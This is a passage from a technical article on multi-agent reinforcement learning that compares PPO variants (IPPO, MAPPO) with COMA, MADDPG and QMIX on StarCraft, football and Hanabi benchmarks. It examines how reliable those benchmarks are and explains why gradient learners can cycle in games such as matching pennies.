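AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each ran a whole side from a single set of network weights, and both trained on computing power that few university groups could afford. Their wins did not show whether policy gradient methods would work on ordinary hardware for a team in which each agent acts on its own observations. Around 2020, many researchers expected these methods to do badly. Yu and colleagues suggest that so few of them tried PPO because they believed it needed far more gameplay to learn than rival methods, and because tuning practices carried over from single-agent work often give poor results in teams.

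### Actor-critic methods built for teams

When a team shares one reward, an agent can't easily tell what its own action contributed. A unit that fights well in a lost battle gets the same bad result as the teammate that ran away. The standard policy-gradient answer to this credit assignment problem was COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. COMA trains a centralised critic $Q(s,\mathbf a)$ that values the joint action $\mathbf a$ in the true state $s$, and gives each agent $i$ its own advantage,

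$$A_i(s,\mathbf a) = Q(s,\mathbf a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\; Q\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},a_i')\big),$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions and $\mathbf a_{-i}$ stands for what the others did. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It estimates how the team would have done if the others had acted exactly as they did and agent $i$ had drawn its action afresh from its policy.

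Suppose the critic estimates the value of the joint action as 12 if a unit attacks and 8 if it retreats, and the unit's policy attacks a quarter of the time. The baseline is $0.25\times 12+0.75\times 8=9$, so attacking has an advantage of 3 and retreating an advantage of $-1$. If a teammate's mistake lowers both values by 10, the baseline also falls by 10 and the advantages stay the same. With a fixed baseline of 9, the same mistake would have lowered the advantage of attacking from 3 to $-7$.

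Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with two versions of independent actor-critic, in which each agent's critic has only local information, on four small battles in the first StarCraft game. With three marines on each side, COMA won 87% of games on average, and the independent versions won 47% and 56%. With five wraiths on each side, COMA won 82%, and the independent versions won 18% and 57%. These results supported the view that independent learners were unsound in practice as well as in theory.

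The counterfactual baseline removes noise but doesn't change the expected gradient, so it doesn't fix the failure in the climbing game. Under random play, the COMA advantage of the row player's A is $17.3$ when the column player picks A, $-22.3$ when it picks B and $-3.7$ when it picks C. The average is $-2.9$, the same as the ordinary advantage of A, so learning still moves the row player away from the best outcome.

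In the same year Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent has its own critic $Q_i$, which takes in all agents' observations $\mathbf x$ and actions, so the method also works when the agents' rewards conflict. The policy $\mu_i$ outputs a single action instead of probabilities, and learning moves that action in the direction in which the critic's value rises:

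$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right].$$

The argument for this critic starts from non-stationarity. Given everyone's actions, the probabilities of the next state are the same whatever policies produced those actions. Old records of play therefore remain valid descriptions of how the environment moves, and MADDPG can learn from a large store of them. (The value of the next state still changes during training, because it depends on what the others will do later.)

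Lowe and colleagues also argued that plain policy gradient is too noisy to work in large teams. In a simplified version of their example, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the team earns a reward only if all choose 1. One round produces a non-zero gradient estimate with probability $0.5^N$, which is less than one in a thousand for ten agents.

The experiments seemed to confirm the point. In one task, a speaker sees the colour of a target and must tell a listener where to go. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% for TRPO, the method that PPO simplifies, and 17.2% for ordinary actor-critic. The listeners trained by the single-agent methods had learned to ignore the speaker and head for the middle of the landmarks.

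### Value decomposition and the StarCraft benchmark

The strongest rivals did without a separate policy. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, which is impractical for a team because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with its size. Value decomposition builds the joint value from one value function per agent. The simplest version adds them up. QMIX, which *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents at length, combines them through a second network $g$ that also receives the true state:

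$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf a)=g\big(s,\,Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,Q_N(h_N,a_N)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0.$$

The slope condition ensures that the joint value $Q_{tot}$ never falls when an agent's own value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own best action, and together these picks maximise $Q_{tot}$. QMIX also learns off-policy, so it can reuse play recorded under older policies.

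QMIX cannot represent every team game. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two players who each have three actions. The team earns 12 if both choose the first action, $-12$ if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Switching to the first action raises the team's payoff if the partner has chosen it and lowers the payoff otherwise, but QMIX must rank a player's actions in the same order whatever the partner does. As a result, it can recommend one of the joint actions worth 0.

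QMIX made its reputation on SMAC, a benchmark in which each unit of a small StarCraft II army is a separate agent and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) reported results on 14 battles. On 3s5z, where each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, QMIX won 97% of its games, COMA won 1%, and a hand-written rule that sends the whole team at the nearest enemy won 42%. On 5m_vs_6m, where five marines fight six, QMIX won 70% and COMA 1%. The paper concluded that off-policy value-based methods learn more from the same amount of play than on-policy policy-gradient methods. *SMIX(λ)* (2019) also treated QMIX as the state of the art on SMAC, given COMA's poor performance.

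That conclusion rested on a single actor-critic method. It covered PPO only if COMA's failure came from something the whole family shared.

### Independent PPO

In 2020 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO, the simplest form of PPO for teams, on 16 SMAC maps. Each agent's critic received only local observations, and the only centralised part of training was that all agents shared the same network weights. After 10 million steps IPPO won 80% of games on corridor (six Zealots against 24 Zerglings), 60% on 6h_vs_8z (six Hydralisks against eight Zealots) and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z (where the enemy has one extra Zealot). It clearly beat QMIX on all three. In the 2019 SMAC study, which classed these maps as super hard, QMIX had won no more than 3% of games on any of them.

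To find the cause, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm. Their version of PPO clips the policy update and limits how far the critic's estimates can move. With both limits removed, the method becomes a variant of the older independent actor-critic, and it did poorly on all six maps they tested. Clipping the policy update was essential, while limiting the critic helped only on some maps.

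Clipping does more than slow learning down, since an unclipped learner with a lower learning rate did not do as well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping offers some protection against non-stationarity by blocking updates that would be catastrophic for the team, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Clipping had also been decisive in the original tests of PPO on simulated robots, where a single agent learned in a stationary environment.

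The published settings make the size of the effect harder to explain. On corridor, each batch held $8\times128\times6=6{,}144$ decisions, from eight parallel games, 128 steps and six agents. Training passed over the batch once, taking one gradient step on each half of 3,072 decisions. At the first step the old and new policies are identical, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping changes nothing. If the runs without clipping used the same settings, all of the difference between them and the clipped runs came from the second step on each batch.

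Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, found that clipping matters less on other tasks. They compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including an unclipped independent actor-critic that takes one gradient step per batch. This actor-critic performed about as well as IPPO on most tasks and better on a food-gathering game. But on the SMAC map 3s_vs_5z, it earned a return of 4.4 against IPPO's 19.4, out of a maximum of about 20. On that map, three Stalkers have to lead five Zealots around for at least 100 steps and kill them one by one.

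### MAPPO on four benchmarks

Yu and colleagues then tested PPO much more widely, both as IPPO and as MAPPO, whose critic receives global information. They used 23 SMAC maps, drills from a football simulator, the card game Hanabi and the particle worlds in which Lowe and colleagues had tested MADDPG. They ran everything on a desktop with a 64-core processor and one graphics card.

MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX each trained for at most 10 million steps on SMAC. MAPPO won 88.3% of games on 6h_vs_8z, where QMIX won 9.4%. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO won 84.4% and QMIX won 82.8%, but MAPPO's results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points compared with 5 for QMIX. IPPO performed close to MAPPO on most maps.

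The old belief about efficiency was correct in some cases. When Yu and colleagues stopped training earlier, to match the amount of play in another study, QMIX led MAPPO by 82.8% to 51.6% on MMM2, a large battle with mixed units. With the full budget, MAPPO reached 90.6% and QMIX 87.5%.

PPO had its largest margins in the football drills. In a drill with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. From corner kicks, the figures were 66% and 16%. Each player's observation already describes the whole pitch, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same method here, and the drills do not test the value of a central critic.

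In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must use limited hints to help each other play cards in the right order. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04, SAD, the best value-based method in the comparison, averaged 22.06, and IPPO only 20.75. During training, MAPPO's critic also saw the player's own cards, which seems to have helped more as the number of hidden hands and partners grew. Training ran for up to 10 billion steps, a thousand times the SMAC budget.

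PPO also succeeded at the speaker and listener task on which TRPO had failed in 2017, and MAPPO did better there than MADDPG. Papoudakis and colleagues got a similar result, with average returns of $-10.7$ for MAPPO, $-13.1$ for IPPO, $-13.6$ for MADDPG and $-30.4$ for COMA, where higher is better. An independent learner with a purely local critic, as in IPPO, could therefore learn to use the speaker's signal. Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, reasoning that fresh play takes little time to generate when the simulator is fast. This favours MAPPO and IPPO over MADDPG, but not over COMA, which is also on-policy.

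Across the 25 tasks, MAPPO was among the best methods and COMA and MADDPG were the weakest. The gap was widest in a simulated warehouse where robots earn a reward only for a completed delivery. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, MAPPO scored 49.4, IPPO 31.8 and QMIX 0.3. But neither form of PPO overcame the difficulty in the climbing game. A team that always chooses (A, A) earns 275 over 25 rounds of the game. Every run of IPPO and MAPPO earned 175, or 7 per round, which is the payoff of the lesser equilibrium (B, B).

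The 9.4% win rate for QMIX on 6h_vs_8z understates what the method can achieve with better tuning. Yu and colleagues tuned PPO and QMIX with searches of equal size, but they did not vary QMIX's exploration schedule, in which the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. Hu and colleagues found that lengthening this phase from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised QMIX's win rate on the same map by 38 percentage points. They also changed the optimiser, used returns over more steps and, on one map, widened the network. With settings chosen separately for each map, their QMIX reached 93% on 6h_vs_8z.

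| Map | QMIX, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70% | 75.8% | 90% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| MMM2 | 69% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 90.6% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49% | 39.1% | 100% | 69.5% | 93.8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2% | 82.8% | 93% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3% | 9.4% | 93% | 84.4% | 88.3% |
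| corridor | 1% | 84.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |

Training budgets differ between studies, so small gaps in the table mean little. The large gaps still show that PPO had caught up with value decomposition on SMAC but had not clearly overtaken it. Even that was a surprise, because COMA had won 1% of games on maps where QMIX won most.

### Details that decide whether PPO works

Yu and colleagues identified five choices that strongly affect MAPPO, and offered a reason for each.

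The scale of the critic's targets matters because returns change greatly as a team improves. In one particle-world task, they range from below $-200$ to 0. MAPPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets, trains the critic on the standardised values and converts its outputs back when computing advantages. In tests, this never hurt performance and often improved it considerably.

The critic's input has to include all the relevant information without being too long. Joining all agents' observations gives a very long input that grows with the team, and it worked badly on maps with many units. SMAC's summary of the state is shorter but omits facts about the individual agent, such as which actions it can take and how far it is from its enemies. Combining that summary with the agent's own observation gave the best results, and removing duplicated features helped further on a few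 maps.

Reusing data too often hurt MAPPO's performance. Single-agent practitioners typically split each batch into 32 or 64 pieces and pass over it tens of times. On hard tasks, MAPPO did best with 5 or 10 passes, and on 22 of the 23 SMAC maps it did best when the batch was not split. When Yu and colleagues split the batch into four, MAPPO failed on every map they selected for the test. They suggest that fewer passes keep each agent's policy from changing too much in one update, which gives its teammates steadier behavior to adapt to. OpenAI Five had also worked best when it used each sample about once, though with much larger batches.

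They explain the effect of the clipping range in the same way. A range of $\epsilon=0.05$ slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final results, while ranges of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. They advise staying below 0.2, but their own settings use exactly 0.2 on all but three of the 22 SMAC maps they list.

The last choice is the batch size. More play per update gives a more accurate gradient estimate, and MAPPO performed poorly when the batch was below some critical size. Above that size, larger batches helped little and could waste play.

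Two details outside this list had effects at least as large. When each agent had its own network instead of shared weights, MAPPO's win rate fell from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z and from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2. Sharing lets every agent's experience train the same network. Because one update then changes every agent, the "independent" learners in IPPO are not fully independent. Sharing alone does not guarantee strong performance, though, because the independent actor-critic that lost to COMA in 2017 also shared its weights.

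The other detail is how the critic handles dead units. The battle continues after a unit dies, so the critic must still predict the team's reward. Its input for that unit then mixes zeros for the unit itself with current data about everyone else. Such inputs make up only about 20% of the training data, and the critic predicts poorly from them. Yu and colleagues replaced the whole input with zeros and the unit's identity number, which lowered the critic's error on most maps and raised win rates.

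### From 0% to 100% on one map

The two PPO studies disagree about how well central critics work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that MAPPO, which uses a central critic, scored 0% on corridor and 9% on 6h_vs_8z, while their IPPO scored 80% and 60%. Yu and colleagues report 100% and 88.3% for MAPPO on the same maps, also after 10 million steps.

The lower figures come from an anonymous September 2020 manuscript quoted by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who don't describe its settings in enough detail to identify the cause. They do say that its critic used the full state, or all agents' observations where the full state was unavailable. When they gave their own IPPO a critic with full state information, it also did substantially worse on hard maps. This fits the later finding that SMAC's state summary lacks facts the critic needs about the individual agent. The treatment of dead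 units or the number of passes over the data could also have contributed.

MAPPO had the same clipped objective and central critic in both studies, yet its win rate on the corridor map rose from 0% to 100%. QMIX improved by the same amount on that map when Hu and colleagues tuned it. A ranking from such a benchmark therefore compares particular programs, with all their settings, and is only weak evidence about the ideas behind them. The claim that local critics beat central ones on hard SMAC maps no longer held once the central critic was better engineered. Hu and colleagues also found that the reported advantages of several successors to QMIX disappeared when all the methods were tuned equally carefully.

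The case against on-policy learning in 2019 had the same weakness. Even COMA could do better than its 1% on 3s5z. Papoudakis and colleagues trained it for longer with their own settings, and it reached a return of 18.9 on that map, not significantly below the best method. It stayed near the bottom on most other tasks, which they attribute to high variance in its counterfactual advantage.

*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports poor results for COMA on every SMAC task tested, and repeats a suggestion that relative overgeneralisation is responsible. That can't be the full explanation, because COMA with accurate critics has the same expected gradient as other actor-critic methods, and MAPPO does well on SMAC even though it also converges to the suboptimal (B, B) in the climbing game.

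### MAPPO and its relatives in 2025 and 2026

Simple PPO is now a common tool for team problems. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of uses in transport, presents MAPPO alongside MADDPG. However, QMIX generally did better than MAPPO on *SMACv2* (2022), a revised and less predictable version of the StarCraft benchmark. Researchers are also still working on credit assignment, the problem COMA was designed to solve. The 2025 study of multi-level advantages reports that its method significantly outperforms the others it tested on SMACv2.

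A newer use is to train several language models as a team. Many multi-model systems give ready-made models different roles or have them debate, and rely on instructions alone for cooperation. *MAPoRL* (2025) instead trains the whole group with multi-agent reinforcement learning. A scorer or verifier evaluates the models' work, and training maximises a value function for each model. The method can be applied to any group of language models whose answers can be scored.

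*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trains teams from preferences for tasks without a numerical score. It pairs records of the current team's play with records from a comparator, such as an earlier version of the team. In one arrangement, each model acts only on its own history, while the comparator acts on the histories of all the models. As in MAPPO, central information is available only during training, but here it goes to the comparator rather than to a critic.

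## How much do StarCraft benchmark scores show?

With good tuning, MAPPO and QMIX both win nearly every game on most SMAC maps. But on many SMAC maps, a team can win while observing almost nothing of the battle, so high win rates there may not show much about teamwork.

### How a SMAC score comes about

Each of the 14 maps in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* fixes the units on both sides and their starting positions. An agent sees everything within a distance of 9 and can shoot at enemies within 6. During training, the team earns rewards for damage, kills and victory, but the published score is only the win rate. A battle that runs out of time counts as a loss.

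*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual protocol. Researchers train a program five times with different random seeds, pause at regular intervals to play 32 test games without exploration, and report the median win rate of the five runs. Each test game changes a run's win rate by about 3 percentage points, and for a team that truly wins 90% of its games, the standard error of one 32-game test is about 5 points. Small gaps between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better. The median can also hide failed runs. If five runs win 95%, 92%, 90%, 0% and 0% of their games, the median is 90% but the mean is about 55%.

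*SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter imitation of SMAC, concluded that StarCraft II's built-in AI never gives the enemy units any orders. This casts doubt on the original study's description of the enemy as the built-in AI, following hand-written strategies. SMAClite's developers reached their conclusion after changing the AI's difficulty level on three maps and also removing the AI player from the game. With the random seed fixed, changing the difficulty left the rewards of randomly acting teams the same to at least ten decimal places. The enemy units follow a single instruction in the map file to advance towards a point, usually where the learning team starts, and attack what they meet on the way.

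### Policies that cannot see the battle

Agents can win from memory when the start is fixed and the enemy is predictable. If nothing in a game is random, each joint action leads to exactly one next state, so some fixed sequence of joint actions is optimal. Each agent can memorise its own part of the sequence, such as "at step 12, attack enemy 3", and needs to know only the time and which agent it is. A policy with only these two inputs is called open-loop.

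*SMACv2* tested how well open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX could play SMAC. These versions had the full state during training but not in play. On four maps (2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane), open-loop MAPPO did as well as MAPPO with normal observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m it did clearly worse but still had a high win rate. *SMACv2* trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved. Open-loop QMIX did well on some of these, including 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO had learned nothing. Neither method learned a good open-loop policy on 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor or 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

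Enemy positions still affected what these policies did, because the environment blocked illegal actions and an attack is legal only if the target is within range. A policy that ranks enemies in a fixed order would therefore attack the highest-ranked enemy in range. If all agents use the same order, they concentrate their fire, which is one of the main skills SMAC was meant to test. Some of the open-loop wins may come from simple rules like this one rather than memorised sequences.

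In a second experiment, the team used a new network to predict trained QMIX agents' estimates of the joint value. The network received either the full observations and state or the same inputs with all unit features hidden. The table gives the typical error as a share of the average value.

| Map | Good open-loop policy found? | Error, features hidden | Error, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | yes | 5.1% | 3.6% |
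| 8m_vs_9m | yes | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | yes (QMIX only) | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| corridor | no | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | no | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | no | 12% | 5.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | no | 21% | 14% |

The four maps without a good open-loop policy also have the four largest errors when the features are hidden, so the results of the two experiments are consistent. But observations can still matter when the error is small. On corridor, the time alone predicts the value to within about 8%, yet open-loop learning fails there, probably because the best action can depend on small differences in value.

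Three of these four maps (corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z) are the ones where IPPO's early results were surprising. The open-loop result therefore discredits many easy wins on SMAC but leaves the best evidence for PPO mostly intact. It doesn't prove that agents need observations to do well on those three maps, because there may be a good open-loop policy that neither method found.

### Random armies and hidden enemies

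SMACv2 changes the battle every time, so memorisation doesn't help. It draws each side's units at random from three types and varies the starting positions. In some battles the two armies mirror each other across the map, and in others the enemy surrounds the learning team. SMACv2 also gives each unit type its sight and attack range from the full game, with a minimum attack range of 2.

Open-loop MAPPO did not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. Hiding all features in the value-prediction test raised the error by at least 12 percentage points on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7 on SMAC.

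Scores fell sharply for normal policies too. After 10 million steps, MAPPO and QMIX won roughly half their games when the armies were equal and very few when the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 units against 23. QMIX learned faster and finished far ahead on two Protoss maps. The final results were otherwise similar, and MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically. The comparison may understate MAPPO's performance, because the team left out the changes to observations and critic inputs that Yu, Velu and colleagues had found important on SMAC.

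Randomizing the armies forces agents to use what they observe, but not necessarily to depend on each other. *SMACv2* calls hidden information meaningful only if one agent sees something relevant to a teammate's decision that the teammate can't see or infer. Such information is rare in SMAC because teammates start close together and can see farther than they can shoot.

The team tested for it with a harder variant in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Every other agent gets one random draw, which succeeds with probability $p$. If the draw fails, that agent cannot see the enemy for the rest of the battle. The variant also no longer blocks illegal attacks, because blocking them would reveal which enemies are in range. With $p=1$, the methods came close to solving some battles. With $p=0$, they struggled to reach even modest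 win rates, and $p=0.5$ was about as hard. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, since nobody knows how well the best possible team would do with so little information.

### Opponents that vary or learn

SMAC-Hard, released in 2024, keeps SMAC's battles but replaces the single enemy script with several and switches between them at random. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on six of its maps in *MARPO*. MAPPO's win rate averaged 84% and QMIX's 68%. On 3s5z, a map that open-loop policies had solved in the original SMAC, MAPPO won 71% of battles and QMIX 35%. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-Hard with enemy teams that are trained and then frozen, and keeps some strategies out of training to test against unfamiliar opponents.

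In the paired mode of Li and colleagues' arena, two algorithms both learn as they play each other for 10 million steps. In the mixed mode, one algorithm trains against nine frozen opponents, eight learned and one built into the game. They tested eight algorithms, including QMIX and COMA but no form of PPO, so the results are only indirect evidence about PPO.

In the paired mode, win rates fluctuated and no algorithm led on every map. DOP, an actor-critic method that can reuse old data, did best overall and led on four of the seven maps for most of training. The average win rates of the other two actor-critic methods tended to fall during training, while those of the value-based methods mostly rose. Because one algorithm's win is another's loss, a falling average can mean that the opponents are learning faster.

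One result shows how much SMAC scores depend on a weak enemy. On 5m_vs_6m, Li and colleagues had COMA, the weakest algorithm in their tests, control the six marines, and every algorithm controlling the five lost almost every game. Against SMAC's scripted enemy, MAPPO and well-tuned QMIX win about 90% of games with the same five marines. Li and colleagues conclude that current algorithms can't cope with unequal armies. But they also note that nine marines cannot beat ten in StarCraft II, which suggests that five have little chance against any competent six. If so, the 90% win rate is mostly due to the script's poor use of its extra marine.

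Training against a script also transfers poorly to other opponents. Li and colleagues pitted agents from the two arena modes against agents trained only on the built-in enemy, and the arena agents won more often.

### Current scores for MAPPO and QMIX

The table combines two recent comparisons. The SMAC and SMACv2 scores come from *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the SMAC-Hard scores come from Wu and colleagues. Both comparisons used five seeds, and all figures are average win rates.

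| Benchmark | Map | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 3s5z | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| SMAC | 5m_vs_6m | 90.5% | 78.5% |
| SMAC | MMM2 | 81.4% | 74.2% |
| SMAC | 6h_vs_8z | 71.2% | 58.6% |
| SMAC | corridor | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| SMACv2 | Protoss, 5 against 5 | 47.5% | 36.8% |
| SMAC-Hard | 3m | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| SMAC-Hard | 3s_vs_4z | 97.8% | 75.8% |
| SMAC-Hard | 2c_vs_64zg | 97.3% | 69.7% |
| SMAC-Hard | 2s_vs_1sc | 85.2% | 61.4% |
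| SMAC-Hard | 3s5z | 71.0% | 34.9% |
| SMAC-Hard | 10m_vs_11m | 53.0% | 65.2% |

MAPPO leads in ten of the twelve rows, but neither study shows that it would still lead if it and QMIX were tuned equally well. Both studies were written to promote a new method built on PPO, with MAPPO and QMIX as baselines. Wu and colleagues gave all methods the same network and optimisation settings, which can suit one method and badly hurt another. In their tests QPLEX, a successor to QMIX, won only 5.7% of games on 3m, one of the easiest maps, where two groups of three marines fight each other.

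The SMAC scores raise a similar doubt. MAPPO's win rate on the corridor map is 54.8% in *MAGIC*, but it was 100% in the 2021 tests by Yu, Velu and colleagues. The new method in *MAGIC* reaches 83.4% on that map, and it also falls slightly short of plain MAPPO's 2021 scores on 6h_vs_8z and MMM2. Differences in training length or settings could explain this, but beating a weak baseline doesn't show that a method improves on the best known result.

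Rankings can also change with the statistical analysis. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that re-analysed published results on six SMAC maps, in which QMIX lost its lead over the simpler method of adding up the agents' values. *SMACv2* cites the same survey as finding that papers at top conferences most often test on a single benchmark, and recommends using several.

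### Longer battles and learned opponents in 2026

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) puts five marines on a larger StarCraft II map, divided by a cliff with two bridges. The marines win by reaching a beacon or by killing all the enemies, and starting positions vary. MAPPO, QMIX and a PPO agent that controls all five marines each trained for 10 million steps with three seeds. Most failures were timeouts, and the teams rarely won by fighting, even with five marines against three. MAPPO improved most on maps where the beacon was close.

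Just finding a route to a distant goal seems to have been a large part of the problem. Hidden information can't explain these failures, because the benchmark has no fog of war. The difficulty of coordinating separate agents can't be the whole explanation either, because the single controller failed in the same way.

MARL-BattleGrounds comes closer to testing teamwork. Two teams of five agents fight each other. The agents have different roles, such as a healer that can't attack, and each sees only part of the map. Hawili and colleagues tuned each method's settings and then trained one chosen run per method for about 250 million steps, mostly against current and recent copies of itself. In a tournament on unseen maps, IPPO with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations, finished first among the six learned teams. It won 579 of its 600 games against three scripted opponents,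 all of which had beaten it when it had trained for 40 million steps. The comparison with QMIX is still not quite even, because QMIX learned from one summed team reward, while IPPO learned from a separate reward for each agent.

The winning team had clear limits. Hawili and colleagues built eight nearly lost positions, each with a known way to win within ten moves. Nine learned and scripted teams together won 23 of 18,432 attempts, and none did significantly better than random play. The researchers also replaced one member of the IPPO team with an agent of the same role from another learned team. The team did worse in 24 of 25 cases, by 0.8 to 7.2 points a game. A team needs 20 points to win. A human expert won all three games against the IPPO team, but this is weaker evidence because the expert had designed the game, had unlimited time to think and controlled all five characters at once.

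### Learning a task and coordinating under uncertainty

The scores are evidence that PPO can learn these tasks. It wins on SMAC maps where open-loop learning failed, and in MARL-BattleGrounds it beats scripted opponents on maps it has never seen. But SMAC agents rarely depend on information that only a teammate has, so even a 100% win rate wouldn't show that PPO can solve hard coordination problems where teammates know different things and each has to act on what the others might know. The SMACv2 variant with hidden enemies does test this kind of coordination, and both MAPPO and QMIX did badly on it.

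The evidence for PPO extends beyond StarCraft to football drills, where MAPPO has a large lead over QMIX. *SMACv2* describes the football simulator as complex and stochastic, so that lead is unlikely to come from memorised moves. But the players see the whole pitch, so the drills don't test coordination with hidden information. Football agents can also overfit to an opponent. Hawili and colleagues cite an agent that learned to beat a frozen earlier agent but played poorly against the built-in agent.

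Hanabi is better evidence for the stronger claim. Each game starts with a newly shuffled deck, so no fixed sequence of moves works well, and players need their partners' hints to know what they hold. MAPPO averages about 23 to 24 points out of 25, which shows that PPO can learn this kind of coordination in small teams. But those partners had trained together and could develop private conventions for what a hint means. In a study that Hawili and colleagues cite, people who played Hanabi rated a learned partner far below a rule-based one, even though the scores did not differ.

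## How can gradient learning fail to settle in a game?

Teammates in Hanabi or SMAC share one reward, so with small enough gradient steps they all improve the same objective, though they can get stuck at a poor joint policy, as in the climbing game. StarCraft II and Dota 2 also have opponents, and whatever raises one side's expected reward lowers the other's. Gradient learners in such a game may never settle, even with only two players, two actions each, and exact gradients.

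### Why several learners can go round in circles

A single agent's expected return $J(\theta)$ is a function that stays fixed while the agent learns, and every small gradient step increases it. The agent can't cycle, because going back to earlier parameters would lower $J$.

With $N$ agents, each agent $i$ follows the gradient of its own return $J_i$ with respect to its own parameters $\theta_i$. Together they follow the combined field

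$$g(\theta) = \left(\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1,\; \dots,\; \nabla_{\theta_N} J_N\right).$$

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues point out in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) that there is no reason to expect this field to be the gradient of any single function. If it isn't, there may be no function that increases along every path, and the argument against cycling fails.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the row and column players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. The row player's expected payoff is $4xy$ and the column player's is $-4xy$, so their gradients are $4y$ and $-4x$. With step size $h$, the updates are

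$$x \leftarrow x + 4hy, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4hx.$$

Suppose the row player starts with heads 60% of the time and the column player with 50%, so $x=0.1$ and $y=0$. The row player has no reason to change, because every strategy does equally well when the column player shows heads half the time. The column player gains by showing tails more often, and with $h=0.05$ its first step takes $y$ to $-0.02$. Now the row player gains by showing heads less often, and each player's change gives the other a new reason to change.

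The squared distance from equilibrium after one step is

$$(x+4hy)^2 + (y-4hx)^2 = (1+16h^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

which is 4% more than before when $h=0.05$. Going from a distance of 0.1 to 0.5 means multiplying the squared distance by 25, and this takes $\ln 25/\ln 1.04$, or about 82 steps.

| Step | Row plays heads | Column plays heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
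| 8 | 50% | 38% | 0.12 |
| 16 | 36% | 50% | 0.14 |
| 24 | 50% | 66% | 0.16 |
| 32 | 69% | 49% | 0.19 |
| 82 | 6% | 73% | 0.50 |

Soon after step 82 a probability reaches 0 or 1 and the updates have to stop there.

The outward drift comes from taking finite steps. In continuous time the players follow $dx/dt = 4y$ and $dy/dt = -4x$, which keeps $x^2+y^2$ constant, so they circle the equilibrium forever at a fixed distance. A finite step moves along the tangent to that circle, so it lands outside. Shrinking the steps over time limits the drift but never reverses it, because a step of size $h$ multiplies the squared distance by $1+16h^2$, which is never below 1. With a step size of $0.05/k$ at the $k$-th update, the squared distance would grow by about 7% in total, and the players would keep circling more and more slowly.

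The problem disappears if both players win when the coins match. Only the column player's gradient changes, from $-4x$ to $4x$, and the combined field $(4y, 4x)$ is the gradient of the shared payoff $4xy$. From the same start and with the same step size, both players reach "always heads" in 13 steps.

Letcher and colleagues turn this difference into a general test. They collect the derivatives of the combined field in a matrix, the Jacobian of the game, and split it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. For the shared-payoff game and for matching pennies, the matrices are

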